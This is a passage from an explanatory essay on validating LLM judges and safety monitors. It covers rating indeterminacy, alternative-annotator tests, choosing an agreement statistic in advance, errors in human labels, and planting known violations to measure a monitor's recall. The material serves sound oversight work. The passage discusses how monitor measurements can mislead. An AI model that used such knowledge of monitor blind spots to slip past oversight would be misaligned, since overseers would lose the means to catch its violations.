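All of these calculations assume that each output has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a rater thinks more than one label is reasonable. A comment might be toxic if it is sincere but harmless if it is a joke. Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one label, and people and LLM judges may choose differently even when they find the same labels reasonable.

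Suppose people consider 70 of 100 comments clearly toxic or clearly not toxic, and think the other 30 could be read either way. When they have to choose, they label those 30 "not toxic". One judge interprets every comment as people do, but labels the 30 ambiguous ones "toxic". A second judge gets 20 of the clear comments wrong and labels the ambiguous ones as people do. The second judge has higher forced-choice agreement with people, 80% to 70%. If the team wants a filter that removes anything a reasonable person could call toxic, the first judge makes the right decision on all 100 comments. The second is right on only 50, because it makes those 20 errors and also lets through the 30 ambiguous comments.

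Forced choices don't contain the information needed to correct this. If 60% of raters answer "not toxic", nobody can tell how many of them would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the full set of acceptable labels from forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" for comments that fit both labels. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every label they find reasonable. For each label, they then compare the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it, and average the squared differences.

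One study tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the study's new measure. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the toxicity task by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the comparison used sets of acceptable labels, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

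The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about human raters. The datasets recorded only the one label each person was forced to choose, so Guerdan and colleagues modeled which other labels people would have accepted. They varied the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges. When that chance was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, did nearly as well as the new one. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the judge's distribution of labels with the distribution of human labels instead of with a majority vote. How much a team would lose therefore depends on how often its raters see two acceptable answers. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and full sets of acceptable labels for 100 items was enough to choose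 judges almost as well as with complete data.

### Whether a judge can replace a person

A team may also need to know whether any of its candidate judges is good enough. A kappa of 0.6 doesn't show this, because human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than that. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose comparing a judge with each human reviewer in turn.

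The test requires at least three reviewers and, typically, 50 to 100 items. It sets one reviewer aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that reviewer is closer to the remaining reviewers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 10, the reviewer is closer on 12, and they tie on 78. The judge then does at least as well on 88% of items and the reviewer on 90%. Because people cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the reviewer's figure. With ε = 0.15, the judge's 88% has to be significantly above 75%. It is, so the judge "wins" against this reviewer even though the reviewer was closer on two more items.

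The procedure repeats this for every reviewer, corrects for the number of tests, and then calculates the winning rate, which is the share of reviewers that the judge beats. A judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. With three reviewers the rate can take only four values, so Calderon and colleagues instead compare judges by the first percentage, averaged across reviewers (88% in this example).

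When violations are rare, the basic version of the test can pass a judge that never flags anything. If one output in 100 breaks a rule and all the reviewers notice it, such a judge is at least as close to the other reviewers as each reviewer is on the remaining 99 items, so it would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which is the better choice for testing a monitor.

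In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six AI judges of German legal exam answers. Five human reviewers graded 45 answers without knowing who had written them, with three reviewers per answer. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human grade, and its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. On answers written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed the test with a winning rate of 0.60, and the other four judges failed. On answers written by language models, all six failed, and GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0.00.

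That last result matters most for overseeing AI, since an overseer reads what AI systems write. But it comes from only 15 answers, or about nine per reviewer. With so few, a judge has to do much better than a reviewer to win, so a failure could mean either a bad judge or too little data. The passes are uncertain too, as the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. A larger allowance (ε) also makes it easier for the judge to win, so the ε of 0.20 that Nagl and colleagues used in a comparison with a single expert is more lenient than 0.15, not stricter as they describe it.

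*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test, from some of the same researchers, that doesn't require a record of which reviewer gave which label. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. It then compares agreement within this mixed panel to agreement within the all-human panel, normally using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The default settings allow disagreement to rise by a tenth, so if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56. The judge passes if its panel stays within this margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

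Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. The count rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues used the best of several prompts for each judge, but this probably overstates how often judges would pass with a prompt chosen in advance. The pass rate depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a judge can replace people on another.

### Fixing the statistic in advance

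There is a good case for agreeing on a standard statistic beforehand. Results become comparable across papers, and researchers can't try several statistics and report the one that favors their evaluator. If two evaluators were equally good and four statistics gave independent results, each evaluator would have a 94% chance of leading on at least one. Real statistics are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still above 50%. Collot and colleagues propose balanced accuracy as the primary statistic for judges, and Calderon and colleagues propose their average percentage as a single measure for many kinds of annotation.

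Requiring every team to use the same agreement statistic could lead a team to deploy the wrong monitor, even if it reported its results honestly. Balanced accuracy would select B for a team that can check only 50 alarms a day, and kappa would select A for a team that must not miss violations.

Most of the benefit of a standard statistic comes from choosing it before seeing the results, and a team can do that with a statistic that fits its own purpose. For a monitor, the team would write down the three figures that determine the comparison: the expected violation rate, the number of alarms that staff can check, and roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A fixed headline statistic is reasonable for a public benchmark because its users have many purposes. The benchmark's maintainers should also publish the four counts for each evaluator, or the individual scores, so that users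 can weight the errors to suit their own purposes.

### Errors in the human labels

No agreement statistic corrects mistakes in the human labels. In the example with 100 violations, reviewers might notice only 50. If so, Monitor A might catch 40 violations, all among those 50, perhaps because it learned from similar reviewers. Monitor B might catch 45 of the 50 that reviewers noticed and 45 of the 50 they missed.

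| | True labels | Reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| A's recall | 40% | 80% |
| B's recall | 90% | 90% |
| A's balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B's balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cost ratio above which B is better | 3.8 | 47 |

B's 45 extra catches now count as false alarms. By the reviewers' labels, B finds only five more violations than A and raises 235 more false alarms, so most teams would choose A. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the reviewers would miss the same kinds of violation again. The replacement tests have the same limit, because they measure whether a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and shared mistakes raise that agreement.

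Some tasks can be checked against something other than human opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges of computer programs with the verdicts of a programming contest, which ran each program to see whether it worked. It also tested whether the judges' scores changed when a single defect was inserted into a program that had passed. The contest comparison used ROC-AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random working program above a random failing one. Gemini scored higher than Claude on this measure (0.77 to 0.70), but the difference was within the noise. Claude was better at detecting the inserted defects (0.84 to 0.75), and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

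Teams can test a monitor in a similar way by planting known violations among ordinary outputs. This measures recall without relying on reviewers to find the violations, but only for the kinds of violation the team thought to plant. It doesn't measure false alarms, so people still have to check a sample of the alarms the monitor raises on the ordinary outputs.
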